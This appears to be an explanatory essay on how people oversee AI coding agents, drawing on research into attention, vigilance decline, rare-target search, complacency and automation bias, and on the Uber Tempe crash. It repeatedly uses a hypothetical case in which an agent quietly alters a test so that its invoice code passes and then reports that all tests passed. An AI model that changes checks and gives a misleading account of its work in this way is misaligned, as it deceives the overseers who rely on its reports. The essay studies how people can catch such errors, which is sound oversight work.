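For a harder test, the same researchers gathered 25 studies in which pilots in realistic simulators encountered something unexpected, such as an aircraft on the runway or a warning light. On average, the pilots missed 32% of these events. The researchers used N-SEEV to predict the miss rates in six conditions, and the correlation between predicted and actual rates was 0.73. All six predictions were within 14 percentage points of the actual rate, and four were within seven. But with only six points, a correlation of that size would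 arise by chance about one time in ten. The researchers also acknowledge that they had no firm basis for the 7.5-second limit except that it gave the best fit, including to these same studies.

Pilots missed 50% of events outside the window when these were a complete surprise, but only 23% when something had already gone wrong earlier in the experiment. N-SEEV predicted a smaller difference, possibly because it adds expectancy as one term among several, so reducing it from low to zero has little effect. The researchers suggest that zero expectancy may differ in kind from low expectancy, which would move the model closer to the multiplicative version. But more of the pilots in the surprise condition had a "highway in the sky", a display that draws the route as a three-dimensional path, and this may have caused some of the difference.

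Pilots who used that display missed 55% of surprising events outside the window, compared with 33% for those who flew without it. A vivid animation of an agent's work could likewise make an overseer miss surprising events by drawing glances away from other panels.

### Change blindness

Change blindness is the failure to notice a change in plain view. It is most likely when the change is unexpected, does not stand out and happens away from where the person is looking. A change normally produces a flicker of movement that attracts the eye, but people miss the flicker if they are blinking, moving their eyes or looking at another window when it happens. They can then detect the change only by comparing the screen with their memory of it, and people remember far less of a screen than they think.

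People who oversee agents are especially likely to miss changes because they spend so much time looking elsewhere. If the list of changed files grows from 11 entries to 12 while a developer reads email, the list will look normal when they return. The remedy is to keep the change visible, for example with a mark that stays beside the new entry until the developer opens it.

A brighter mark may still go unnoticed. In *Modeling the control of attention in visual workspaces*, Steelman, McCarley and Wickens (2011) developed a version of the model that predicted how misses and response times in an alert-detection task depend on colour similarity, distance from the point of gaze and moving visual noise. A red mark that is obvious on a still screen could therefore be hard to spot among spinning progress icons and scrolling text.

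### Eye tracking on monitoring dashboards

Experiments with dashboards confirm that a well-placed highlight can draw people's attention to a change they don't expect, but they also show that highlighting has a drawback. In *Understanding and Predicting Temporal Visual Attention Influenced by Dynamic Highlights*, Wu and Feit (2025) tracked the eyes of 28 people as they monitored several simulated drones on a screen with 32 icons for values such as battery level and wind speed. Participants pressed a key when a value became critical, and at random moments they answered questions about other icons. In about half of the critical situations, the icon's background turned yellow.

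People caught 96% of critical situations with the highlight and 75% without it. Their average response time was 1.3 seconds with the highlight and 5.2 seconds without it. Within a second of appearing, the highlighted icon received about half of all attention to the icons, compared with around a tenth for a critical icon with no highlight. The effect had mostly worn off after five seconds.

When one icon was highlighted, people explored the rest of the screen less, and looked about half as often at the other icons covered by the awareness questions. They scored 0.49 on those questions, compared with 0.51 when nothing was highlighted, a difference that could be chance. But only five of the 20 question rounds came during a highlighted situation, so the experiment might have missed a modest loss of awareness.

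These conditions favour the highlight because every yellow icon marked a real problem, and a problem occurred in about four out of five 15-second intervals, so participants had good reason to look. An agent's serious errors are much rarer, and most warnings about them may be false.

Wu and Feit also trained a neural network to predict how much attention an icon would receive from one moment to the next, given the screen, the timing of the highlight and the drone's state. For highlighted icons, its predictions were off by about five percentage points on average, compared with 11 for the best of three existing models. A designer could use such a tool to compare layouts before recruiting testers. However, the network learned from a single drone display with one kind of highlight, so nobody knows how well it would work for a screen full of agent logs. In *Dashboard Vision*, Yang, Hou and colleagues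 note that most existing models of this kind were designed for single charts, not for dashboards with several views. *Intelligent support for Human Oversight* (2026) describes highlighting policies trained on simulated gaze.

Gaze data also don't show why someone looked. Zhou, Hong and Porfirio (2026), in *Attune*, recorded people's eye movements as they watched two robots at work, then replayed selected shifts of gaze and asked what had caused them. Participants shared some patterns and differed in others. A long look at a panel may mean that the overseer has found a problem, that the wording is confusing or that the panel keeps moving. A designer needs to ask which it was before changing anything.

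### Why drivers have a two-second limit

In 2013, the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) used research on glances to set numerical limits in its voluntary guidelines for screens and other devices built into cars. According to FenderBender's *NHTSA Releases Guidelines to Minimize Distracted Driving* (2013), the main limits are two seconds for a single glance away from the road and 12 seconds in total for a task. The U.S. Department of Transportation says carmakers should make any task that exceeds these limits unavailable while the car is moving.

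The limit on single glances has the clearer rationale. A car at 100 kilometres per hour travels 56 metres in two seconds, and Gardner Web's *NHTSA Proposes Guidelines to Reduce Driver Distraction* mentions earlier research in which risk rose sharply when drivers looked away for longer. For the limit on total time, Radio World reports that NHTSA used tuning a car radio as its reference task and concluded that 12 seconds was the appropriate maximum.

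Commenters objected to both the choice of task and the resulting number. NHTSA (2013) responded to some who complained that it had not shown tasks of more than 12 seconds to be less safe, and to others who wanted stricter criteria. NHTSA did have evidence that distracting tasks are dangerous. In a study it published with the guidelines, text messaging doubled the risk of a crash or near-crash and took drivers' eyes off the road for a total of 23.3 seconds. But texting also involves long single glances, busy hands and a distracted mind, so its risk does not show where to set a limit on total time looking away.

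A two-second limit would make little sense for an overseer at a desk, who has no road to watch. At an average speed, a person reads about eight words in two seconds and 48 in 12 seconds. A display that kept every look within those limits would prevent the reading that oversight requires.

The reasoning behind the limit still applies because it concerns what can go wrong while nobody is looking. An overseer can safely look away from an agent for as long as its action can still be undone, minus the time needed to switch to it, judge the action and intervene. If the new invoice code goes live in five minutes, and the developer needs 20 seconds to switch and 150 seconds to check the code, the developer can look away for 130 seconds. If the agent waits for approval before the code goes live, the developer can safely be away all afternoon. The limit depends on the agent's next action, so it cannot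 be one number for all displays.

NHTSA's test method may be more useful to designers of status displays than the limits NHTSA sets. Instead of tracking a driver's eyes, a tester can use shuttered glasses that imitate glancing between the road and a screen. In one NHTSA study, the glasses switched between open and closed every 1.5 seconds. A designer could show overseers a status display in the same way, then ask which agent needs attention and why. If they cannot answer after a few openings, the display requires more reading than its designer intended.

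### What a glance cannot judge

A glance is enough to see that a light is red or that an agent has been waiting for four minutes, but a command can be harder to judge. Suppose the agent asks permission to run eight lines that clear out old invoices. The second line looks up a folder's name and stores it, and the seventh deletes the folder with that name inside the shop's main directory. If the lookup finds nothing, the stored name is blank, and the seventh line deletes the main directory itself.

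Each line looks ordinary on its own. To see this danger, the developer has to connect the second line with the seventh, then work out whether the lookup could fail. The answer may be in another file. Looking at the command more often would not help, because the developer can't understand how the lines work together from half-second looks at each one.

Whether information needs careful reading depends on how much the overseer has to work out, not on length alone. In the invoice example, the agent's final note that all tests passed took less than two seconds to read, but its meaning depended on whether the tests were still right. Overseers can take in information at a glance if they already know the few values it can have and what to do about each. They need to read it carefully if the right response depends on how its parts fit together or on something that is not in view.

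Some items belong partly in each category. If a panel shows the old and new expected tax side by side, the developer can see at a glance that the figure has changed, but has to look up the tax rules to know which is right. To find the boundary, designers can show people an item for a second or two, record what they decide, and then let them study it for as long as they like. If many change their minds, the item requires reading.

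N-SEEV does not cover this second step, because it stops once the eye reaches the event. In N-SEEV, an overseer who looks at a dangerous command within 7.5 seconds counts as having noticed it, but may still approve it. Miss rates from such models are therefore likely to be too low for any event that an overseer has to read to understand. MIDAS, by contrast, distinguishes detecting an object from comprehending it, and makes comprehension depend partly on how long the person looks.

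A designer can reduce reading time by adding a label, such as "deletes files", that the developer can take in at a glance. The developer then relies partly on the judgement of whoever or whatever wrote the label, and a wrong label can make a dangerous command look safe.

Reading also interrupts the scanning that the models describe. While the developer spends 150 seconds reading one agent's code, they glance at the other two agents rarely or not at all, and are likely to notice only changes visible at the edge of their vision. This favours placing a small row of status lights near the text and keeping the lights still unless an agent needs help. The text should also stay still, because if the log scrolls while the developer is reading the fourth line of a command, they have to choose between understanding that command and keeping up with the next.

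## Why detection falls during long monitoring

An overseer who looks at the right panel at the right moment can still miss a problem, and this becomes more likely the longer a session lasts. Psychologists call this effect the vigilance decrement. They began to study it in the Second World War, when British radar operators on long flights missed more German submarines as their watch went on, even though they were well trained and had obvious reasons to stay alert.

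### Mackworth's clock test

In 1943, the psychologist Norman Mackworth was commissioned to find out why radar operators were missing submarines (Hemmerich, Luna and colleagues, 2025, *Understanding vigilance and its decrement*). He turned the radar watch into a laboratory task, the clock test, and published the results in 1948.

Shalev's *Mackworth's clock is still ticking* describes a six-inch pointer that moved around a plain white surface, one step per second. It skipped a step 12 times in 20 minutes, and the observer had to report each skip. So about 1% of the movements were signals, the same base rate as in the earlier example of 1,000 agent actions.

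*Vigilance and Target Detection*, a review of research on monitoring, reports that when observers watched for two hours without a break, detection fell by about 10% after the first half-hour and then declined more slowly. Observers who rested for half an hour after their first half-hour recovered completely. Observers who also had to wait for a telephone message did worse overall, but their detection rose sharply when the message came after an hour and urged them to try harder. Warning observers in advance to expect more signals at a certain time made no difference. Klein and Feltmate (2025), in *The vigilance decrement*, classify both the telephone call and the rest period as interruptions, and the interruption may have mattered more than the encouragement.

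Later studies confirmed the decline but disagreed about its size. Teichner (1972), in *Predicting Human Performance III*, compared 37 studies and found that detection of stationary signals, such as a spot of light, fell only slightly, with almost all of the loss occurring in about the first 35 minutes. Moving signals, such as Mackworth's pointer, produced larger losses, which he attributed partly to tired eyes. He also considered the evidence weak because most experimenters had given people little practice and few had properly measured how well people detected the signal when fresh.

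According to *Vigilance and Target Detection*, at least half of the final loss in detection occurs in the first 15 minutes. An overseer who takes a break every two hours will therefore work at a reduced detection rate for most of each session.

An experiment by the FAA, the US aviation regulator, used something closer to a status display. For two hours, 52 people watched a simulated air traffic display with 16 aircraft labels and reported a particular change in the letters and numbers. The change occurred ten times every half-hour, and people took significantly longer to detect it as the session went on.

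### What makes the decline steeper or shallower

One influence on this decline is the event rate, the number of events per minute that a person has to check, whether or not they are problems. Another is memory load. Klein and Feltmate describe a 1979 experiment in which Raja Parasuraman varied both. In the easier version, each event was a burst of noise and the signal was a tone inside the noise, so listeners didn't have to remember earlier events. In the other version, each event was a tone and the signal was a slightly louder tone, so listeners had to remember the normal loudness. Events came 15 or 30 times a minute for 45 minutes.

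In all four combinations, people reported fewer signals and raised fewer false alarms over time. Their sensitivity, measured by *d′*, fell only when events came fast and the comparison depended on memory.

In 1995, Judi See and colleagues combined 138 conditions from 42 studies and found that sensitivity losses were much more common than this rule predicts. The average effect size was 0.71, a substantial loss. When people had to compare a signal such as a change in brightness with what they remembered, the effect grew from 0.38 at low event rates to 0.72 at high ones. But when they could judge similar signals without relying on memory, it fell from 0.91 to 0.74, although the 0.91 came from only seven conditions.

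The most relevant results for an overseer of AI agents are those for letters and digits at high event rates. The effect was 0.47 without a memory load and 0.76 with one, though the 0.76 comes from only five conditions. These results modestly support showing the old and new expected tax side by side, because a developer who sees only the new figure has to remember the old one, which becomes harder as edits go by faster. Grouping routine actions into one line would reduce the event rate, but it could also hide a bad action inside the group.

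Stronger signals improve detection and keep it more stable over time. Detection also improves as signals last longer, up to about four seconds. The number of things to watch has a less consistent effect. *Vigilance and Target Detection* describes one experiment with three displays in which detection fell from the first signal, but also others in which people watched 6 to 36 sources for hours with little or no decline. People in those other experiments still missed many signals, so detection can be poor even when it doesn't decline.

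### Lower sensitivity, a stricter threshold and lapses

A fall in hits can come from lower sensitivity, from a stricter threshold or from lapses, in which the overseer stops paying attention for part of the time. In the earlier example of 1,000 actions with ten problems, each cause could reduce the hits from eight to six:

| | Hits | Misses | False alarms | Measured *d′* |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
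| Start of the session | 8 | 2 | 99 | 2.1 |
| Lower sensitivity | 6 | 4 | 99 | 1.5 |
| Stricter threshold | 6 | 4 | 30 | 2.1 |
| Attention lapses for a quarter of actions | 6 | 4 | 74 | 1.7 |

The second row assumes that the false-alarm rate stays at 10%, and the last row assumes that the overseer never steps in during a lapse. Lapses lower the measured *d′* even though the overseer still judges the actions they attend to as well as before. Someone who looked only at *d′* might think the problems had become harder to see and redesign the panel, when the overseer needed a break.

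Lapses are also hard to recognise from outside, because someone who is barely checking the work can still look active in a record of clicks. In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), a study of people working with AI agents, participants said they could keep prompting and approving while checking only whether the agent had finished or the application ran. One said that when busy, "I might not even realize that I am doing it mindlessly."

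### The dispute over sensitivity

For years, many researchers accepted See and colleagues' conclusion that people become worse at telling signals from other events. In 2016, David Thomson and colleagues argued that much of this apparent loss was an artefact. Many modern vigilance tasks are so easy that people raise almost no false alarms. If people then adopt a stricter threshold, hits fall but false alarms barely can, so calculated sensitivity drops.

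Klein and Feltmate describe how Thomson's group tested this by having people watch a stream of words and respond to four-legged animals. For some participants, the stream also included animals without four legs, which drew more false alarms. When the researchers compared only responses to the two kinds of animal, they found that the threshold for responding had become stricter but sensitivity had not fallen. Fraulini (2017), in *A critical examination of research theoretical underpinnings*, disputed the argument's theory and methods. Klein and Feltmate agree that the argument leaves out much of the literature, and think it is unwarranted to reject sensitivity loss completely.

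In 2021, Jason McCarley and Yusuke Yamani proposed a better way to separate the causes. They vary the strength of the signal and plot how often people respond at each strength, which produces an S-shaped curve. A stricter threshold moves the curve sideways, and lower sensitivity makes it less steep. Lapses lower its top, because an inattentive person misses even an obvious signal. McCarley and Yamani compared the curves from the beginning and end of a task and found all three changes.

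Later studies with the same method have mostly supported only two of these causes. *Changes in Response Criterion and Lapse Rate as General Mechanisms* reanalysed data from 553 people and attributed the decline to a stricter threshold and more lapses. *Deconstructing the Vigilance Decrement* tested 356 people under conditions chosen to encourage a loss of sensitivity, with 40 events a minute in moving visual noise. It found decisive evidence against that loss and attributed an earlier finding of sensitivity loss to a faulty statistical model. The balance of evidence now favours stricter thresholds and more lapses as the usual causes, though sensitivity may still fall in some tasks.

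These experiments used simple visual signals. *Computational Modeling Reveals Minimal Vigilance Changes in a Cognitive Monitoring Task*, by Gyles, Yamani and McCarley, used a task more like reading an agent's output. It asked 180 people to imagine they were guarding a computer network. Every 1.5 seconds, four new three-digit numbers appeared, and people pressed a key if the numbers were high enough overall to suggest an attack.

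The hit rate fell by about one percentage point between the first and last four minutes of a 12-minute session, a difference that could be due to chance. Lapses rose from an estimated 5% to 7% of decisions, but people also became better at judging the numbers, which partly offset the lapses. This is encouraging for overseers who mainly read text and figures. But the session was short and 20% of the events were attacks, so the result is weak evidence of how well overseers would catch an agent's one serious error in an afternoon.

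### Rival explanations

According to resource depletion theory, close monitoring uses up a limited mental capacity, which rest restores. This would explain why Mackworth's observers recovered after half an hour's rest, why people often report stress and fatigue after monitoring, and why harder tasks tend to produce steeper declines. The theory does not explain as easily why detection can improve without rest, as it did after the telephone call.

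Other researchers attribute the decline to understimulation, because monitoring gives people so little to do that they begin to respond mindlessly or think about something else. In a version of this idea, Thomson and colleagues propose that mental capacity stays the same, but people gradually lose control over how much of it they give to the task. The growth in lapses supports this explanation. However, understimulation alone does not explain why people find monitoring tiring or why the decline is worse on many harder tasks.

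A third explanation is that monitoring keeps people from doing other things, which become more attractive as time passes and nothing happens. A developer watching an agent, for example, cannot write code or answer messages at the same time, and gradually turns their attention to those tasks. In some experiments, rewarding good performance improved vigilance, which supports this explanation. *Looks Fine to Me* also supports it, since participants said they adjusted their oversight to the stakes, the time available and their interest in the task. However, these are self-reports, and the study did not measure how many errors participants caught.

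Robison, Flores and Rudd tested depletion against the other two explanations in *Periodic performance feedback and cognitive ability interactively mitigate the vigilance decrement* (2026). In a nine-minute task, 595 students watched for a zero among similar shapes, with a ten-second pause after each of the first four blocks. During each pause, half of the students saw their accuracy for the block they had just finished. Sensitivity fell by about 0.17 per block without feedback and by 0.03 with it. Both groups had the same rest, so the researchers argue that depletion cannot explain the difference.

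The result is strong evidence that much of the decline is avoidable, at least over nine minutes. It does not show whether attention drifts because people lose control of it or because they find something better to do, since both explanations predict that feedback will help. A defender of depletion could also point out that the feedback group improved after the first block, which suggests these students had been holding back some effort. Because *d′* was the main measure, part of the decline in the other group may have been lapses.

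None of these theories fully explains why people adopt a stricter threshold. They may do so partly because they learn how rare signals are. Practice rounds often contain many more signals than the real task, so people start out expecting too many and then adjust. Klein and Feltmate cite an analysis of 30 studies that supports this explanation, but expect several causes to operate at once in most cases. Separately, people check a system less when they trust it because it is usually right.

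### Missing problems because they are rare

Some misses happen because problems are rare, however long the session has lasted. Researchers call this the low-prevalence effect. In 2005, Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues had people look for tools among other everyday objects in an artificial baggage-screening task. People missed 7% of targets when half of the images contained one and 30% when only 1% did, according to *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect*.

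In *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect*, Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026) combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications. When targets were rare, people's threshold for reporting one was stricter by 1.8 standard deviations on average, but their sensitivity did not reliably change. Smaller studies tended to report larger effects, so the average may be too high. Most of the studies used base rates between 2% and 5%, far above the rate of serious misconduct by AI agents.

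A searcher can miss a rare target by looking at it and dismissing it, or by stopping too soon. *Using Eye Movements to Understand how Security Screeners Search for Threats* reports that when targets are rare, people look at fewer objects and decide sooner that nothing is there. Developers may stop early for a similar reason. Mitchell and colleagues describe how experienced developers assume code is correct if it passes its tests. In the invoice example, a developer with this habit would stop searching before reaching the altered test.

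Professional experience does not prevent the effect. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* cites studies that found it in trained radiologists and US airport security officers, as well as in drivers looking for hazards. Caruso and colleagues found no reliable difference between professionals and novices.

*Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception* explains how such searches differ from the clock test. Mackworth's signal disappeared in a moment, whereas a radiologist can study an X-ray for as long as necessary. A developer watching a live log is like Mackworth's observers, while one reviewing finished code is more like the radiologist. Keeping the code on the screen gives the developer time to find an error, but people who expect no error may not use that time. Rest is unlikely to solve this problem, because a rested reviewer also knows that errors are rare.

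### Breaks and rotation

Breaks mainly help with lapses and fatigue. Mackworth's schedule of half an hour on and half an hour off restored detection completely, but continuous cover on that schedule requires two people. Klein and Feltmate describe an experiment in which 30-second interruptions every five minutes markedly reduced the decline and took up about 9% of the session. But Robison and colleagues' control group got worse despite ten-second pauses, so a very short pause may not be enough by itself.

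A display can offer the overseer a break when no agent needs attention and pause risky actions until they return. Without the pause, nobody is watching during the break. Two overseers can take turns instead, but the one who takes over has to find out what each agent is doing. If that takes five minutes, changing places every half-hour uses ten minutes of each hour. A person who oversees their own agent often has nobody to take turns with, and switching to other work is a poor substitute if they are still thinking about it when they return to monitoring.

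### Feedback

Feedback reduced the decline in Robison and colleagues' experiment, but it can make the low-prevalence effect worse. Caruso and colleagues found that people shifted further towards a strict threshold when they were told after every search whether they had been right. Most of this feedback confirms that there was nothing to find, so people learn to expect nothing. Feedback after a whole block had no reliable effect on the threshold, although all six estimates of that effect came from one publication.

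An occasional summary therefore seems safer than a message after every check. It should report the overseer's misses and false alarms separately, not just overall accuracy. If 1% of actions were problems, an overseer who never stepped in would be 99% accurate despite missing every problem.

Some researchers have made people more willing to report targets by exaggerating how many they had missed. In a mammography task that Caruso and colleagues describe, this reversed the usual bias and made people too ready to report a cancer. Doing the same to an AI agent's overseer would lead to more needless interruptions, and the overseer would probably trust the display less after discovering that its figures were false. Rewards are an alternative that doesn't require deception. In *Graded prioritisation of targets in search*, unequal rewards helped people find rare targets, but rarity still had a stronger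 influence than reward.

Accurate feedback also requires knowing the right answer. When a developer approves an altered test, the display cannot report the miss until someone finds the incorrect invoices.

### Planted test events

Planting problems is one way to know the right answer. Airport scanners can insert images of weapons into X-rays of real bags and then display whether the screener caught them. This makes targets less rare and measures how many the screener misses.

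The evidence that planted targets improve detection is mixed. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* describes seven attempts by Wolfe and colleagues to reduce the low-prevalence effect, including slowing people's responses and having them search in pairs. Only bursts of frequent targets with feedback increased detection of rare ones, and they also increased false alarms. In breast screening, *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* found that planted cases did not improve sensitivity over having two people screen each case.

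If the developer's three agents each complete four turns an hour, with ten actions per turn, they take 120 actions an hour in total. At one serious problem per 6,000 actions, the developer would encounter one about every 50 hours. Planting one problem an hour would raise the base rate from under 0.02% to about 0.8%. But if each planted problem took 170 seconds to review, including switching, the developer's utilisation would rise from 95% to almost 100%, so the developer would need to drop an agent before planted problems were added.

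Measuring the detection rate may be more useful than any improvement in detection. If the developer caught 35 of 50 planted problems, the estimated detection rate would be 70%, give or take about 13 percentage points. The estimate would apply only to real problems that resemble the planted ones, and it would be too high if the developer learned to recognise the planted ones. The system must also remove every planted error before it reaches the live shop, even if the developer approves it.

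No one appears to have run an equivalent of the clock test on people who oversee AI agents, with serious errors as rare as they are in real work and detection measured over several hours. Researchers could do this during ordinary work by planting errors. They could vary the length of a session and the time of each planted error, then compare detection in the first 15 minutes with detection later. They would also need to count false alarms to distinguish a lapse in attention from a stricter threshold for reporting errors.

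## Complacency: checking less because the system is usually right

Overseers miss some errors because they are tired or because signals are rare, but they also check a system less when it has usually been right. Psychologists call this complacency if the person checks less than the risk warrants. Automation bias is a related habit of accepting the system's output or advice instead of checking it oneself. A developer who leaves an agent's changes unopened because the last 30 were fine may be complacent. A developer who opens the altered test, reads the agent's note that the test was out of date, and approves the change without looking up the tax rate shows automation bias.

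Complacency and automation bias tend to produce different errors. Wickens, Clegg and colleagues examined what people do the first time a decision aid fails after a run of correct advice, in *Complacency and Automation Bias in the Use of Imperfect Automation*. They link wrong advice to automation bias, because people follow it, and missing advice to complacency, because people don't notice they need to act.

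Complacency and vigilance decline are easy to confuse because both make an overseer catch fewer problems. Vigilance decline grows with the time spent watching, while complacency depends on the system's record and on the other tasks the overseer has to attend to. A well-rested developer who learned to trust an agent last week can be complacent in the first minute of today's session.

### Three tasks at once

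Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993) provided the first experimental evidence that complacency harms performance. In their main experiment, 24 people without pilot training operated a simple flight simulation in half-hour sessions. They steered to keep a marker on target and pumped fuel between tanks, while an automated system monitored the engine gauges and corrected malfunctions. They also had to notice any malfunction the automation missed.

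For half of the participants, the automation's reliability stayed constant, with the system handling either 87.5% or 56.25% of malfunctions. For the others, it alternated between these two levels every ten minutes. People caught about 82% of the automation's failures when its reliability varied, but only about 33% when it was constant. The difference appeared after about 20 minutes with the automation.

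Time alone cannot explain this gap, because both groups worked equally long. In a second experiment, people who had only the gauges to watch caught failures very efficiently, whether or not reliability varied. If boredom had caused the misses, people with nothing else to do should have performed worse.

The automation in this experiment failed often, missing between two and seven of every 16 malfunctions. A coding agent makes serious errors much less often, so a developer has more reason to trust it and fewer chances to see that it can fail.

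### Why experience does not cure it

*Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, a 2010 review by Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey, found complacency in experts as well as novices and concluded that simple practice does not overcome it. The review also found that training and instructions do not prevent automation bias, which affects teams as well as individuals.

They explain both habits mainly by where people direct their attention. Someone with several tasks moves attention away from the automated one, and when nothing bad happens, they are encouraged to move more away. Noticing a failure interrupts this process, but the failure may already have caused harm.

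The problem tends to get worse as automation takes over more of the work. In 2014, Linda Onnasch and colleagues combined 18 experiments that compared different degrees of automation. They ranked a system higher if it did more of a given job or took on later stages of it, such as choosing an action as well as analysing the situation. They then correlated this ranking with the ranking of people's performance. The average correlation was 0.51 for routine performance, so more automation generally helped, but −0.34 after the automation failed and people had to take over. Situation awareness also tended to fall as automation increased.

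The harm was most likely when automation went from helping people analyse information to helping them choose what to do. AI agents are well past that point, since they choose actions and carry them out. However, the result for performance after a failure comes from only nine experiments, of which two showed no effect and two showed a positive one. Jamieson and Skraaning doubt that such experiments can predict performance in complex workplaces, which they think differ in kind from simple systems.

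According to slides hosted by NASA, transparency can reduce the harm from failures while keeping the benefits of automation, because it supports situation awareness. It can do this for AI agents only if overseers look at what the display shows.

### When rarely checking is the right choice

Neville Moray and Toshiyuki Inagaki argued in 2000 that researchers were too quick to call missed failures complacency. Checking one system takes time away from checking others, so how often someone should check a system depends on how often it fails and how serious a missed failure would be. A very reliable system should therefore be checked rarely. But someone who checks it rarely will usually be looking elsewhere when it fails, and may miss the failure even if they have divided their attention as well as possible. To show that the person was complacent, researchers have to work out how often they should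 have checked and show that they checked less.

A small calculation illustrates the point. Suppose an agent now issues the online shop's invoices and occasionally starts making an error that continues until the developer finds it. If the developer checks every *T* hours, an error lasts *T*/2 hours on average, and

time lost per hour = *c*/*T* + *λrT*/2

where *c* is the time one check takes, *λ* is the number of new errors per hour and *r* is the repair time added by each hour that an error lasts. The total is lowest when *T* = √(2*c*/*λr*).

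Let a check take 170 seconds and always find the error. Each hour that an error lasts produces 50 wrong invoices, which take four minutes each to correct, so *r* is 200 minutes. The best checking intervals are then:

| New errors | Best interval between checks | Average time an error lasts | Checking and repair time per hour |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| One every 5 hours | 23 min | 11 min | 15 min |
| One every 50 hours | 71 min | 36 min | 4.8 min |
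| One every 500 hours | 3 h 46 min | 1 h 53 min | 1.5 min |

If an agent fails a tenth as often, the developer should check it about a third as often. In the middle row, the developer checks exactly as often as they should, but an experimenter who counted errors as caught only if they were found within ten minutes would record about six in every seven as missed.

This argument weakens the 1993 experiment's evidence for complacency but does not eliminate it. Half of the people in the constant-reliability group used automation that missed seven of every 16 malfunctions, so it is hard to believe they were right to check so little. But calculating how often they should have checked would require knowing how serious an error was in each of the three tasks.

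A 2008 study by Elin Bahner and colleagues met Moray and Inagaki's demand for a standard, at least for a task in which the necessary checks are known. The researchers gave people an automated aid that diagnosed faults in a simulated life-support system, and they knew which readings a person had to consult to confirm each diagnosis. People consulted fewer readings than they needed. Those who had seen the aid fail during training checked more.

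Overseers also rarely know the true failure rate. They estimate it from the failures they notice, and people who check badly notice fewer. If the developer's checks catch only one error in three, an agent that makes an error every 50 hours will seem to make one every 150 hours. The formula then gives a checking interval of about two hours instead of 71 minutes, so a developer who follows it exactly will still check too little.

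### The crash in Tempe

In March 2018, a test vehicle run by Uber's self-driving division struck and killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. An operator sat in the driver's seat to watch the road and take over in an emergency. NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), the US safety board's report on the crash, reconstructs the last six seconds from vehicle data and a camera that faced the operator:

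| Seconds before impact | Driving system | Operator |
|---:|---|---|
| 6 | | Looks down |
| 5.6 | Detects the pedestrian but classifies her as a vehicle | Looking down |
| 5.2 to 1.5 | Switches between "vehicle", "bicycle" and "other" | Looking down |
| 1.2 | Calculates that a collision is imminent and holds back braking for one second, with no alert | Looking down |
| About 1 | Still holding back | Looks up |
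| 0.2 | Sounds an alert and plans a gradual slowdown | Looking at the road |
| 0.02 | | Steers left |

The operator had placed a phone at the bottom of the centre console, which streamed a television show throughout the trip. While the vehicle was moving on public roads, the operator spent 34% of the time looking down towards that spot. In the last three minutes, the operator glanced down 23 times, and seven of those glances lasted at least three seconds. The longest glance of the trip lasted 26.5 seconds, on the same stretch of road where the crash later happened.

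A tablet on the dashboard displayed the route and the vehicle's movement, and the operator could use it to record unusual events. It required no input during the last 19 minutes before the crash. The NTSB does not describe any message on the tablet saying that the system had repeatedly changed its classification of what was in the road. The operator reported using the tablet just before the crash, but its records show no interaction.

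Uber had removed other protections. Until autumn 2017, a second person rode in each vehicle and recorded events on a laptop. The tablet made recording simpler, so Uber assigned it to the operator in the driver's seat and could then run more vehicles. Uber also disabled Volvo's own collision warning and automatic braking whenever Uber's system was driving, partly to avoid radar interference. In simulations that assumed perfect sensors, Volvo's braking avoided the collision in 17 of 20 versions of the pedestrian's movement. In the other three, it cut the impact speed to below ten miles per hour.

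The NTSB concluded that the operator's prolonged distraction was a typical effect of complacency. Moray and Inagaki's stricter test supports the finding that the operator checked too little. An attentive operator would have had about two to four seconds to prevent the crash, so the operator needed to look at least every few seconds. The competing task, a television show, had no value for the job.

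Whether the system's good record caused the distraction is less certain. The operator had completed the route 73 times with the system driving, which could easily build trust. But the operator put the phone in place before the drive, and someone who disregarded the rules might have done the same on a first trip. The NTSB calls the longest glance deliberate distraction. Vigilance decline is a poor explanation, because that glance came only about 15 minutes into the trip on public roads.

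The problem also went beyond one person. Uber rarely reviewed its videos of operators, yet over about ten months it found 18 who had broken its phone policy. *Effect of Partially Automated Driving on Mental Workload, Visual Behavior and Engagement* (Vasta and Biondi, 2025) describes earlier findings on ordinary drivers as mixed, though some studies found that drivers looked away from the road much more often when automation was on.

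An earlier alert might have helped. About 19 minutes before the crash, the system sounded a warning that it was about to disengage, and the operator took control three seconds later. The NTSB calculated that braking hard within 3.5 seconds of the first detection would have stopped the vehicle in time. If the system had alerted the operator at first detection, another three-second response would have left half a second to spare. But Uber had introduced the one-second delay because it feared false alarms, and an alert for every object the system could not identify would have produced many more.

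### Developers who check the plan instead of the work

People who oversee coding agents usually have a better reason to look away, because they have other work to do. Dhanorkar and colleagues found that the 17 developers they studied took shortcuts when reviewing finished work. Several assumed that the agent had followed its plan. One looked at the plan, objected to anything that seemed wrong and ignored the steps that followed: "I don't care what it does in between."

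This shortcut works only if the agent keeps to its plan. In the invoice example it did not, so a developer could study the plan for an hour without finding the altered test. The calculation above applies only to checks that can find the error, so it does not cover reviewing the plan again.

Some developers also treated passing tests as proof that code was correct. Others trusted the agent more when they knew less about the subject, which is closer to automation bias than to complacency. One developer had used an agent to write a feature in a programming language that was new to them a month earlier. They had reviewed every line and thought the lines "looked legit", but they had little basis for judging the result.

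The researchers consider these shortcuts necessary adaptations to more output than anyone can review, rather than laziness, which is close to Moray and Inagaki's position. Some developers matched their checking to the risk. They let agents run freely on prototypes but reviewed changes to existing products carefully, in one case more strictly than they would a colleague's code. The interviews did not measure how many errors got through, so they cannot show which shortcuts were efficient and which were complacent.

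### Displays that support checking and displays that reassure

A plan is more useful when the display compares it with what the agent does. *The Work Behind Delegation* (2026) found that developers kept the plan visible while the agent worked instead of relying on the agent to remember it. A display could also mark actions that were not in the plan, with a label such as "edited a test (not in plan)". Agents have good reasons for many departures, so the display should probably mark only consequential ones, such as changes to tests or deleted files. Without this comparison, a visible plan with a row of ticks could make overseers more confident that the agent is following it.

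Showing reliability by task type helps an overseer decide where to check. Suppose an agent has completed 140 tasks and made four errors, so it has been right 97% of the time. Three of the errors came in 14 changes to tax calculations, so the agent was right only 79% of the time on tax, but 99% of the time on the other 126 tasks.

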